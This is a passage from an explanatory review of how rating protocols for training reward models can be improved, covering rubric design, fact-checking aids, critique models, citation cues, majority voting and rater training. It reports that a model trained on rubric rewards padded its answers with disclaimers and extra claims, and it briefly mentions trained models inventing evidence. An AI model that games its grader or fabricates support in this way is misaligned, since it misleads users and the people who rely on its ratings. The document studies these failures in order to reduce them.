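These criteria came from RubricHub, an automatically generated collection. Physicians wrote the criteria in HealthBench, but the imbalance appears there too, with presence criteria having 76.1% of the weight and absence criteria 22.5%. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this happens because a writer can list the facts an answer should contain but can't list all the ways it might mislead or ramble.

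To see what such rubrics encourage, the researchers trained a small language model using the RubricHub criteria as the reward. An AI grader decided which criteria each answer met. The table below shows how often answers met each kind of criterion before and after training. The last column shows how strongly meeting the criterion correlated with length among answers to the same prompt from eight stages of training.

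| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before | Met after | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% | 0.37 |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% | 0.32 |
| A style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% | 0.11 |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% | 0.42 |
| A mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% | 0.30 |
| Absence of something unwanted | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% | −0.09 |
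| Absence of errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% | 0.07 |

The correlation with length was 0.525 for all presence criteria together and −0.005, practically zero, for all absence criteria. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the number of incorrect claims rose along with the total number of claims. The largest gain was in disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer, whatever the question.

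Three leading AI models then compared answers from before and after training. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged without it. Without the rubric, they rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

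Some of this reversal comes from replacing one set of instructions with another. The judges without a rubric were still told to score conciseness and to rank a short, fully accurate answer above a longer one with several errors. The judges were also all language models. People who like long answers might have preferred the trained model with or without a rubric.

Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations don't prove that presence criteria made the answers longer. They trained each model only once per setting and did not try a rubric with heavier absence criteria. The explanation is still plausible, because adding a sentence is usually enough to meet another presence criterion.

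*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) suggests that a correlation between length and score may not show a bias toward length. For each of six AI judges scoring by a rubric, longer answers to the same question tended to get higher scores, with median correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. But when the study compared writing styles, answers of about 230 characters and answers of about 520 had nearly identical average scores (0.875 and 0.868). The judges gave higher scores to answers that covered more of the criteria, and longer answers to a given question usually covered more.

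The two results are compatible. A judge who follows a rubric strictly may give no credit for length itself, which is an improvement. But if the rubric credits background information and disclaimers, the longer answer still wins. The bias has moved from the judge to the criteria, where a developer can find it more easily by reading them and counting those that favor longer answers.

### Setting the penalties

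Developers' instructions to rubric writers help explain the imbalance. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), an essential fact has a weight of 5 and a pitfall only −1 or −2, so a sentence that contains one essential fact and two pitfalls can still gain a point. The instructions also allow pitfalls that begin "Does not mention", which penalise omissions and so further favour answers that include more.

*MoReBench* (2025), on moral reasoning, uses a symmetrical scale from −3 to +3. An error that makes an answer harmful lowers the score as much as a critical point raises it. An "unhelpful tangent" scores −1, so rubric writers who follow the scale can penalise irrelevance explicitly. But if the tangent includes a "nice-to-have" detail, which scores +1, the net effect is zero.

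Another method is to add a penalty for errors to each presence criterion. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), most criteria give full credit for a correct statement, half credit for a partly correct one, none for an omission and minus half for an error. An answer that gets a point wrong therefore scores lower than one that leaves it out, a distinction an ordinary yes-or-no criterion can't make.

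A half-point penalty for errors reduces the incentive to bluff but does not eliminate it. If a guess has a probability p of being right, its expected score is p − 0.5 × (1 − p), which is positive whenever p is above one third. A model with a 40% chance of getting a dose right would still gain, on average, by stating one. Raising the penalty to a full point would move the threshold to one half. The method also penalises only mistakes about points in the rubric, so an invented claim about something else is not penalised unless another criterion covers it.

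The wording of a criterion also matters. Mahmoud and colleagues examined 53,447 cases in which the AI grader used in training accepted a criterion that all three stronger models rejected. In 36.0% of them, the criterion had several parts and the grader accepted an answer that met only some. In 34.6%, the grader credited something that the answer only implied or left without the required support, and in 29.4% it accepted something related but less precise. Splitting "explains the cause and gives two treatments" into separate criteria should prevent many errors of partial fulfillment. Hurried human raters may well make the same mistakes, although the study did not test them.

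### Rubrics that favour experts

A September 2026 study by Meta, described in Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), found that an ordinary rubric can make judgments worse than having none. Researchers removed a section, such as the introduction, from a published computer science paper and had a language model write a replacement. An AI judge then compared the two versions. Depending on the models involved, the judges preferred the AI-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. When the judge used a rubric that GPT-5.6 had written for each task, the AI-written section scored higher every time.

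Length can't explain much of this, because the researchers kept the replacements within about 15% of the original's word count. Without a limit, early replacements had been two or three times as long as the original. According to Novaknown, Meta found that the generic rubrics tended to penalise experts for things they had left out on purpose and to reward breadth and fluent prose. The burn example showed the same weakness, but here the answers were about the same length.

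Meta's solution was to learn the rubrics from examples of expert writing. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. Take a passage by an expert and split it into a context and a continuation.
2. Have a model write its own continuation, which the researchers expect to be worse.
3. Train a rubric writer to produce criteria that give the expert's version the largest possible lead.
4. Train the model to score well on those criteria, then repeat the process with the improved model until the rubric writer can't find a gap.

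In a preliminary check on 52 paper sections, seven rounds of revising the criteria changed the average gap on held-out papers from 4.2 points in favour of the model to 2.76 points in favour of the experts. So criteria can favour expert writing, even on papers that weren't used to write them.

Criteria can favor an expert's version over a model's without measuring quality. The procedure assumes that the expert's version is better and searches for any criteria that favor it. Those criteria might capture experts' more careful choice of material, or only models' overuse of certain phrases. A criterion based on such phrases would pass the same check, but it would be another surface cue.

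The evidence from people is thin. Novaknown counts 38 human judgments, 18 of them by the researchers on sections of their own papers. In blind comparisons, people preferred the model trained on the learned rubrics to the untrained version 16 times to 2 for papers and 19 times to 1 for stories. These large margins don't show how people would compare the experts' sections with the AI-written ones, the comparison the learned rubrics are meant to get right. The study also didn't give either kind of rubric to human raters, who might ignore a bad criterion that an AI judge would apply literally.

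## Fact-checking aids for raters

Raters using a rubric that penalises errors still have to notice them. Fact-checking aids, such as the map in the Rome example, are meant to help them do so.

Most aids are now language models, which creates a new risk that raters will accept an aid's verdict even when it is wrong (over-reliance). If every rater sees the same wrong verdict, the aid can bias them all in the same direction.

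### How an aid checks a sentence

Researchers at Google DeepMind built an aid and tested which parts of its output help raters. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, describe how they trained Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, to check one sentence at a time by copying the work of human fact-checkers. The model follows five steps:

1. Split the sentence into separate factual claims.
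2. Search the web for evidence for and against each claim.
3. Select the most relevant quotations, word for word, from the search results.
4. Explain whether the quotations support each claim.
5. Give a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence, which is accurate only if every claim is.

For example, the model splits a sentence saying that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C into two claims, that strawberries contain the vitamin and that they contain a significant share of what a person needs. It then finds one page that recommends 40 mg a day for adults and another that lists 58.8 mg per 100 g of strawberries.

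The researchers ran the model 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs, which left about 33. They took the most common verdict as final and used the share of remaining outputs with that verdict as the model's confidence. If 20 of 33 verdicts were "accurate", the final verdict was "accurate" with 61% confidence.

A protocol can show raters all of this output or only part of it, such as the quotations without the verdict.

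### Sending uncertain sentences to people

Jain and colleagues tested the model on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence, and the majority label counted as correct. The raters in the experiments came from the recruitment site Prolific and had no special training in fact-checking, but they could search the web.

Individual raters without the aid were right 75.1% of the time. The majority vote was right 80.6% of the time according to the main text, but 84.7% according to the appendix. The AI model alone was right 87.7% of the time, so replacing the raters with the model would have improved the labels.

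Combining the two worked better still, because the model was much less accurate when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, its verdict was right 60.5% of the time and the raters' majority vote 71.3%. On the other 1,638 sentences, the published figures imply that the model was right about 92.4% of the time. Using the model's verdicts there and the raters' votes on the uncertain sentences gives:

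accuracy = (1,638 × 0.924 + 280 × 0.713) / 1,918 = 0.893

The combined accuracy of 89.3% is 1.6 points higher than the model's alone. This figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off on the same sentences they used to test it. The method also depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong, because raters never see errors the model makes with high confidence.

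### Quotations with and without a verdict

The researchers then tested whether the aid could help people with the uncertain sentences, even though its verdicts there were less accurate than theirs. They divided raters into ten groups of about 72. One group worked without the aid, and the other nine each saw a different form of its output:

- One group saw only the search results, and another saw the search results and the selected quotations.
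- Six groups saw different combinations of quotations with reasoning, verdicts and confidence.
- One group saw a "debate", which consisted of two full outputs that reached opposite verdicts.

Only the search results with quotations significantly improved raters' accuracy. The table compares raters who had this aid with raters who had no aid and raters who also saw the reasoning and verdicts. The figures are for individual ratings, not majority votes. I calculated the 45% from the other figures in its row and the model's accuracy.

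| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Model's verdict right | Model's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Reasoning and verdicts helped raters most when the model was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. Quotations alone helped less when the model was right, but they did no harm when it was wrong.

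This is probably because a model can find good evidence and draw the wrong conclusion from it. A rater who sees only the quotations has to interpret them and may avoid the model's mistake, while one who also sees the reasoning is given an argument for the wrong verdict. Jain and colleagues sorted the sentences by the final verdict, not by whether the quotations were sound, so they could not test this explanation directly.

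Raters also over-relied on the model's verdict when it came with a confidence score but no reasoning. A verdict alone lowered their accuracy on sentences the model got wrong, but the drop was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that showing only a verdict is safe.

The debate format avoided over-reliance, but raters were no more accurate than without the aid, even when one of the two outputs was right. Raters had twice as much text to read as in the next longest format and may have ignored it.

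Paying raters to be accurate did not solve the problem either. In a separate test, raters earned a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. Among raters without the aid, the bonus raised accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% on sentences the model got wrong. But raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on those sentences than raters without the aid.

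### The effect of practice

The study's best result came from another round in which raters saw search results and quotations for the uncertain sentences. Their majority vote was right 84.5% of the time on the 280 sentences. Combining these votes with the model's verdicts on the rest gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when raters had no aid.

The aid may not explain the two-point difference between 89.3% and 91.3%. The 89.3% came from the first round of the study, while the round that produced the 91.3% was open to people who had already taken part. Practice made a large difference. Without the aid, individual accuracy on the 280 sentences rose from 67.3% in the ten-group experiment to 74.1% in the final round. The aided raters behind the 91.3% were individually 75.1% accurate, only one point higher.

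The final round is a fairer test for practised raters because the aided and unaided groups worked at the same time. These are the overall results when the researchers used majority votes for the uncertain sentences:

| What raters saw | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| No aid | 90.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 90.5% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| The same, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

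Quotations no longer made a significant difference. On the 280 sentences, the full output with confidence lowered individual accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%.

The ten-group experiment is still good evidence that quotations help less experienced raters, since those groups also worked at the same time. But developers often employ the same raters for months, so a developer who tests an aid once, on new raters, could keep using it after it has stopped helping or become harmful.

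### Source passages or explanations

An earlier experiment found a similar trade-off. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each as true or false. The claims came from a game in which players use Wikipedia to write statements meant to fool other players.

One group saw only the claims. Other groups saw ten relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia, a short explanation that ChatGPT wrote from those paragraphs, or both. The last group saw two ChatGPT explanations, one for each side. The table shows how often people were right when ChatGPT's single explanation reached the right verdict and when it didn't.

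| What people saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people were right 73% of the time with the paragraphs and 74% with the explanation. They took 2.5 minutes per claim with the paragraphs and 1.0 with the explanation. But the explanation badly misled people when it was wrong, and a developer who looked only at these totals would miss that and choose the explanation.

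The table also suggests that an aid has to be right roughly 70% of the time before its explanations beat its sources. Compared with the paragraphs, the explanation gained 8 points when ChatGPT was right and lost 19 when it was wrong, so the two break even at 19 / 27. ChatGPT was right 78% of the time, so the explanation came out slightly ahead.

The same calculation for the DeepMind aid puts the break-even point at about 74%. The model was right on only 60.5% of the uncertain sentences, so quotations did better. The two studies therefore agree more closely than their overall results suggest, although the estimate assumes people would react the same way to a more accurate aid.

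Even when an aid's verdicts are accurate enough to help raters, a developer may get better labels by using the verdicts directly and saving the raters for other cases. ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78% of the time, while people who read its explanations were right 74% of the time.

Showing the source paragraphs next to ChatGPT's explanation did not clearly prevent over-reliance. When ChatGPT was wrong, people who saw both were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for those who saw only the paragraphs. With 16 people in each group, this difference is uncertain.

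### Explanations that point to the evidence

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, January 2026) seems more encouraging. In the study, 208 people saw eight claims, each with an AI system's verdict, its numerical certainty and two source documents they could open on the same screen. Two of the three groups also saw an explanation that quoted or summarised parts of the documents. One type of explanation justified the verdict, and the other described what made the system more or less certain.

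For each claim, people chose whether to use the AI verdict or do more research. They used wrong verdicts 39.5% of the time with the first type of explanation, 32.1% with the second and 35.5% with no explanation. The differences were not significant. Warren and colleagues suggest that explanations focused on evidence make flaws in the reasoning easier to spot.

This does not contradict the other two studies, because the researchers made different comparisons:

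| | Jain and colleagues | Si and colleagues | Warren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people decided | Whether a sentence was accurate | Whether a claim was true | Whether to use an AI verdict |
| Group without any aid | Yes | Yes | No |
| Group with evidence but no verdict | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI verdicts that were right | 60.5% of uncertain sentences | 78% | 50%, by design |

Everyone in Warren and colleagues' study saw a verdict, so the study couldn't measure how much over-reliance the verdict itself caused. It found only that adding an explanation did not detectably increase over-reliance. Participants could also choose "do more research", a safe option that raters who must choose between two answers usually lack. Each person saw only four wrong verdicts, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

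The study is more useful on how to present evidence. In earlier experiments that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10–28% of people clicked on links to sources. In this study, the documents were on the same screen, and 64% of people opened both documents for every claim. The explanations seem to have replaced some of this reading. People opened every document 83% of the time without an explanation, but only 55–57% with one.

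Evidence can also have surface cues. In one study, researchers removed the names of the sources, and some people trusted a document more because it contained statistics. An aid that selects quotations full of numbers could therefore make a claim look better supported than it is.

### Written critiques

Searching the web will not reveal every error. A reviewer can find some bugs in a program only by reading the code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to help by writing critiques of answers, with each comment attached to a quoted passage.

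To train CriticGPT, OpenAI's contractors added subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written and recorded each bug. They then rated critiques of that code, already knowing at least one bug that a good critique should mention. This made the ratings more consistent, because raters no longer had to find the bug themselves to judge whether a critique was right.

CriticGPT caught more of these bugs than contractors did reviewing the code themselves. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. On bugs that ChatGPT made by itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

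CriticGPT's value as an aid depends more on how people perform with it than on how it performs alone. Some contractors started from a CriticGPT critique that they could edit. Their reviews covered more of the serious problems than those of contractors working alone, and contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own critiques. The contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments, which suggests that they did not simply accept them.

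An aid that makes more comments catches more real bugs but also reports more that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by changing how much their selection method rewarded each additional comment, but they don't know which balance gives the best labels. A long list of complaints may also impress a rater for the same reason a long answer does, so the critique could introduce its own length bias.

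The researchers also tried the method on ChatGPT training data that a rater had called "flawless", most of which was not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem with an answer, another contractor read the critique and reviewed the answer. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

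The critiques probably revealed errors that the first raters had missed, but the comparison exaggerates how much they helped. The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, which were probably worse than average. Nobody checked the contractors' decisions against a known correct answer, so some contractors may have accepted problems that CriticGPT invented. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics can remove some human biases while introducing new, consistent ones.

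### Citations as evidence and as a cue

A model can supply evidence for its own answers. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) were early systems that quoted sources to support their answers, partly so that raters could check claims without researching them from scratch. Many chatbots now search the web and cite pages in their answers.

Citations help only if raters read the cited sources. Otherwise, they are another surface cue, because an answer with many references looks well researched whether or not the sources support its claims.

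In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analyzed about 12,000 votes by users who compared answers from two AI systems with web search. Their Bradley-Terry regression included features such as the number of citations. Users tended to prefer answers with more citations (a weight of 0.209) and longer answers (0.334), though the effect of length was less than half as large when users wanted to look up a fact.

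For about 800 conversations, a language model compared each cited page with the claim it was supposed to support. The preference weight was 0.29 for citations that supported the claim and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so irrelevant citations were associated with almost as large an increase in preference as supporting ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

These results are correlational. An answer with many irrelevant citations may also be better in other ways, and the language model may have misjudged some of the pages. But if users were checking the citations, irrelevant ones should have helped much less than supporting ones. The results are a good reason not to count citations as a fact-checking aid unless the protocol makes raters check them, for example by showing the relevant passage and asking whether it supports the claim.

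When the answering model picks its own quotations, nothing pushes it to include evidence against its answer, and training may reward it for finding quotations that look convincing. The models that Wen and colleagues trained invented evidence in much the same way. A separate aid that searches for both supporting and contradicting evidence, like DeepMind's, is safer in this respect.

### From checked claims to preference labels

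Most of these experiments measured whether people could judge a claim or find a bug. There is much less evidence on whether aids improve preference labels.

In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) tested aids on pairs of answers, but the annotators were AI systems. A language model first decides whether a web search, a program that runs code or a mathematics checker would help. It runs the chosen tools on both answers and picks the better answer. If no tool seems useful, an ordinary AI judge decides.

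The researchers knew which answer in each pair was correct. For long factual answers, for example, they had added errors to one of the two. The table shows how often two AI judges picked the correct answer with and without the tools. Both judges used GPT-4o, but the second had much more detailed instructions.

| Task and judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers, simple instructions | 63% | 81% |
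| Long factual answers, detailed instructions | 78% | 80% |
| Difficult programming, detailed instructions | 38% | 72% |

On the factual answers, better instructions alone produced most of the improvement that the tools did. The tools helped much more with programming, where the judges without them did worse than chance. The correct programs came from an existing collection and the wrong ones from GPT-4, so the judges may have preferred the style of code written by a similar model. Running the programs removed most of that disadvantage, which is the study's clearest evidence that checking can overcome a preference for style.

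The tools did not help on every task. On difficult school mathematics, accuracy with them was only about 56%, and the judge given detailed instructions did better without the tools. On simple programming tasks, where judges were already more than 97% accurate, the tools lowered accuracy by up to nine points.

Findeis and colleagues also asked people to compare the factual answers without these tools. Ties made up 18% of their judgments, and they picked the correct answer in 76.83% of the rest. This suggests that a search tool could have helped them. The protocol behind Skywork's open reward models lets human raters use such tools on preference pairs.

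A sentence-level aid would also need to be very accurate to settle a comparison between long answers. If each verdict has a 91.3% chance of being right, the best figure in the DeepMind study, and errors are independent, the verdicts on a ten-sentence answer will all be right only about 40% of the time. A rater may still choose the better answer despite a wrong verdict, but sentence-level accuracy is a poor guide to how often that will happen.

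The developer also has to decide how verdicts on individual claims should affect the preference between two answers. Suppose a long answer makes 20 claims, two of them false, and a short answer makes five, one of them false. Counting errors favours the short answer, but comparing error rates favours the long one (10% against 20%). Padding an answer with easy, true statements lowers its error rate without making it more useful, so an aid that reports the percentage of correct claims could strengthen the length bias even if every verdict is right.

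## Rater training, repeated ratings and agreement

Developers seldom know which of two answers is better, so they often judge a protocol by how much its raters agree, which they can measure without an answer key. Low agreement is a useful warning because, if a question has one right answer and two raters disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that the standard training method also treats disagreement as noise around one fixed preference, which would make higher agreement a sign of less noise.

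High agreement can mislead, because raters also agree when they make the same mistake. In the example about Rome and New York, each rater picked the confident wrong answer 62% of the time. Two independent raters would then give the same verdict 53% of the time:

agreement = 0.62² + 0.38² = 0.53

Having raters look at a map raised how often they picked the correct answer from 38% to 62%. The rates of correct and wrong picks swapped, so agreement stayed at 53%, and a developer who tracked only agreement would conclude that the map hadn't helped. If raters instead came to favor the confident but wrong answer even more, and picked it 90% of the time, agreement would rise to 82%. Correcting for chance doesn't help, because it compares raters with random guessing, not with the correct answers. In this case, the corrected figure would rise from 0.06 to 0.64 even though the labels got worse.

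### When voting helps

Majority voting has the same weakness. If five independent raters each pick the wrong answer with probability p, the chance that the majority picks it is:

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

Majority voting averages out raters' independent errors but amplifies the errors they share. If each rater has a 62% chance of preferring the wrong answer, a majority of five raters would prefer it 72% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 89% of the time. A reward model that fits the five-rater majority labels exactly would score the wrong answer 0.9 higher in log-odds than the correct one, compared with 0.5 for individual labels.

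Majority voting improves accuracy on a given pair if each rater is more likely than not to judge it correctly and the raters' errors are independent. Raters who are right on average across the dataset can still become less accurate on some pairs when their votes are combined. Suppose raters are right 80% of the time on 70 ordinary pairs and 38% of the time on 30 pairs where a confident tone hides an error. Five-person votes raise overall accuracy from 67% to 74%, but lower accuracy on the 30 misleading pairs from 38% to 28%. Majority voting also raised overall accuracy in the DeepMind fact-checking study, but overall accuracy can rise even as bias gets worse.

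Majority voting can also lose a correct answer that only some raters know. In an earlier version of the example, 40% of raters knew the geography and always chose Rome, while the rest judged by tone and chose it 18% of the time. Among groups of five, 92% would include at least one person who knew the answer, yet the majority would choose Rome only 52% of the time. It would be better to send split votes to someone who can check the facts than to drop the dissenting scores. HelpSteer2 gained some of its agreement by dropping them.

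### Experts and crowdworkers

Experts should notice more errors than crowdworkers. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired experts in seven fields, all with at least a bachelor's degree in their subject. For each question, taken from Reddit, an expert chose the better of two answers and wrote a paragraph explaining why. A person wrote one answer in each pair, and either a second person or GPT-3 wrote the other.

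The researchers then read 50 of these explanations and 50 from crowdworkers who had compared answers for OpenAI's WebGPT. Experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and crowdworkers 20 times. Experts also gave completeness as a deciding reason 12 times, compared with 6 for crowdworkers, who were more likely to decide by conciseness or specific detail.

These counts probably exaggerate the difference, because the experts' explanations were about three times as long and the two groups judged different questions. Mentioning accuracy also doesn't prove that a rater caught the errors. The experts reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on each question, while Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers typically spent less than three minutes on a pair, so some of the benefit of hiring experts may come from giving them more time.

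Xu and colleagues paid $3.25 per question, or only $6.50 to $13 an hour, so a developer who needs doctors or lawyers should expect to pay far more.

The experts still favoured longer answers, choosing them 68% of the time, compared with 52–57% for WebGPT's crowdworkers. The two groups judged different answers, and the experts cared more about completeness, which often takes more words, so the gap doesn't show that experts are more biased. In MultiPref, where experts and non-experts judged the same pairs, the experts favoured longer answers slightly less.

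Experts in the same field also disagreed with each other, with chance-corrected agreement ranging from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. Xu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to experts giving different weight to qualities such as completeness and clarity, rather than to a failure by any of them. A developer who treated low agreement as a sign of poor raters might therefore replace people who understand the subject.

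### Brief training

Training crowdworkers costs less than hiring experts, but a few minutes of it may not be enough. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked crowdworkers whether stories, news articles and recipes came from a person or from GPT-3. Separate groups first received one of three kinds of training:

- Written instructions, which named features that could help (repetition and factual errors) and features that could mislead (grammar, spelling and style).
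- Three practice texts, with the correct answer and an explanation after each guess.
- The same practice texts, each next to a text from the opposite source.

| Training | Accuracy | Agreement, by type of text | Answers marked "definitely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.00 to 0.05 | 50% |
| Written instructions | 52% | 0.05 to 0.11 | 49% |
| Practice texts | 55% | 0.05 to 0.06 | 65% |
| Paired practice texts | 53% | 0.06 to 0.08 | 53% |

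Only training with single practice texts significantly improved overall accuracy, and the gain was not significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately. The training had a larger effect on the reasons raters gave. The share of reasons about a text's content rose from 25% to 50%, and the share about its form fell from 47% to 33%. Raters also became much more confident, but only slightly more accurate.

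Agreement between raters was a poor indicator of which training worked. It was highest, at 0.11, among those who had read the written instructions and were judging stories, but they were right only half the time.

The small effect of the written instructions suggests that a similar instruction, telling raters of chatbot answers to ignore style, may not help much either. But recognising GPT-3's writing is a different task from judging an answer, and the texts may have contained few clues that anyone could learn to use.

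### Practice with agreed scores

Longer training has a better record in workplace appraisal, where people rate how well employees do their jobs. In frame-of-reference training, raters learn what each quality means, score sample performances, and discuss with a trainer how their scores differ from the ones experts agreed on.

Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud (2019), in *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?*, report the results of two meta-analyses of rater training. Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, found that frame-of-reference training improved accuracy by 0.83 standard deviations. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, included more than four times as many studies and found an improvement of 0.50 standard deviations. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average trained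 rater is more accurate than about 80% of untrained raters by the first estimate and 69% by the second.

Even the smaller estimate may be too high. *Rater training* (2017) reports that earlier studies lacked rigorous control groups, which made it easier to show an improvement. It used a stricter control group and still found that repeated practice improved accuracy.

Rater error training, which teaches raters to recognize and avoid named biases such as the halo effect, has a worse record. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues cite evidence that it reduces these biases but can also make ratings less accurate. Stamovlis (1990), in *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training*, notes that it can introduce new biased response patterns. For example, a rater who has learned to distrust similar scores may vary them even for an employee who is good at everything. A warning about long or confident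 answers could similarly lead raters to mark down good answers for being long or confident.

The workplace findings apply only partly to preference labels. Accuracy in those studies means closeness to experts' scores, so if the experts like long answers, trained raters will learn to like them too. Workplace raters also judge the same few qualities each time, while each new prompt can require knowledge of different facts. Practice can teach raters how much to lower a score for padding, but practising on a geography question won't help them notice a wrong dose of medicine. Frame-of-reference training should therefore do more to reduce the weight raters give to style than to help them find errors.

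Training is unlikely to remove all differences between raters. In medical education, *The do’s, don’ts and don’t knows of direct observation of clinical skills* reports that supervisors who watch the same consultation rate it differently whatever form they use, and that training reduces these differences but doesn't eliminate them.

For chatbot answers, a developer could base the agreed scores on answers with deliberately added errors or padding. The scores would then not depend on the experts' taste, at least for the added flaws.

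### Filtering out inconsistent raters

Another approach is to repeat some items and remove raters whose judgments change too much. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found one person in the PRISM dataset who scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. It recommends repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. Repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 budget.

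To see how filtering affects labels, the researchers used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be to answer each of 150 prompts. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers compared how much a person's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. This is a weaker test than repeating items because prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, so a careful rater who distinguishes between them may look inconsistent.

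On average, the more consistent half of the raters gave scores 13 points higher than the less consistent half. In simulated majority votes by groups of five, drawing raters only from the more consistent half, rather than from everyone, changed the verdict on 17 prompts, or 11%.

The paper's abstract reports 18.6%, which seems to include another 11 prompts whose verdicts changed when the researchers drew only from the less consistent half of the raters. A developer would not use that half, so 11% is the better estimate of filtering's effect. The 13-point difference also overstates the effect, because removing half the raters would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

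Filtering by consistency therefore makes the labels stricter as well as less noisy. It is unknown whether it makes them better, because the prompts have no correct harm score and the researchers leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

The researchers also acknowledge that consistency checks can't detect a rater who consistently applies the wrong standard. A rater who always picks the longer answer will pass every repeat. In the Rome example, the biased rater would even score higher on a consistency check. A rater who notices the quality gap and ignores tone picks the correct answer 73% of the time, so two independent judgments of the pair match 61% of the time. A rater who misses the error and judges only by tone picks the wrong answer 82% of the time, which raises the match rate to 70%.

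Counterfactual pairs can reveal raters who favor a confident tone. Suppose each rater judges 20 pairs in which a confident and a hedged version state the same well-established fact, and the developer flags anyone who picks the confident version at least 15 times. This would catch about 86% of raters with the tone bias in the example and wrongly flag 2% of those without it. If nearly every rater is flagged, too few will remain, and the developer has to change the task or the training instead. The check also requires a record of who gave each label, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets don't reliably include one.

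### Specialist prompts

Rules about which prompts a rater may skip also affect how many errors raters catch. In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* covered a TechCrunch report about contractors who evaluated Google's Gemini models. Under the old guidelines, they were supposed to skip prompts that required expertise they lacked, such as in coding or mathematics. The new guidelines reportedly required them instead to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and note that they lacked knowledge of the subject. One contractor objected that skipping was supposed to improve accuracy by passing the prompt to someone better qualified.

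Google replied that raters give feedback on style and format as well as content. It said the ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but, taken together, help it measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson told Engadget that the new wording wouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters would judge only the parts they understood, such as formatting.

This defence is reasonable if Google keeps judgments of formatting separate from judgments of accuracy. But according to Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses*, the contractors also assessed truthfulness. Raters who can't follow a medical answer may understand little more than its tone, length and layout. If they give it an overall score, that score will mostly reflect those surface cues. The notes could help if Google used them to discard such scores or find a specialist, but its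 statement didn't mention the notes.

Raters can give useful feedback on formatting without having to guess about accuracy. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recommends offering a "cannot judge" option and tracking how often raters use it. If many raters choose it for the accuracy question on a medical prompt, the developer knows to send that prompt to a doctor.

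## Whether reward models learn less bias from better labels

Better labels don't guarantee a less biased reward model. A reward model learns whatever helps it tell chosen answers from rejected ones. Surface cues can help even when raters ignore them, for example if emphatic answers are right more often than hedged ones. Researchers therefore have to test the reward model as well as the labels to find out whether a new protocol reduces the bias.

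### What a decisive test needs

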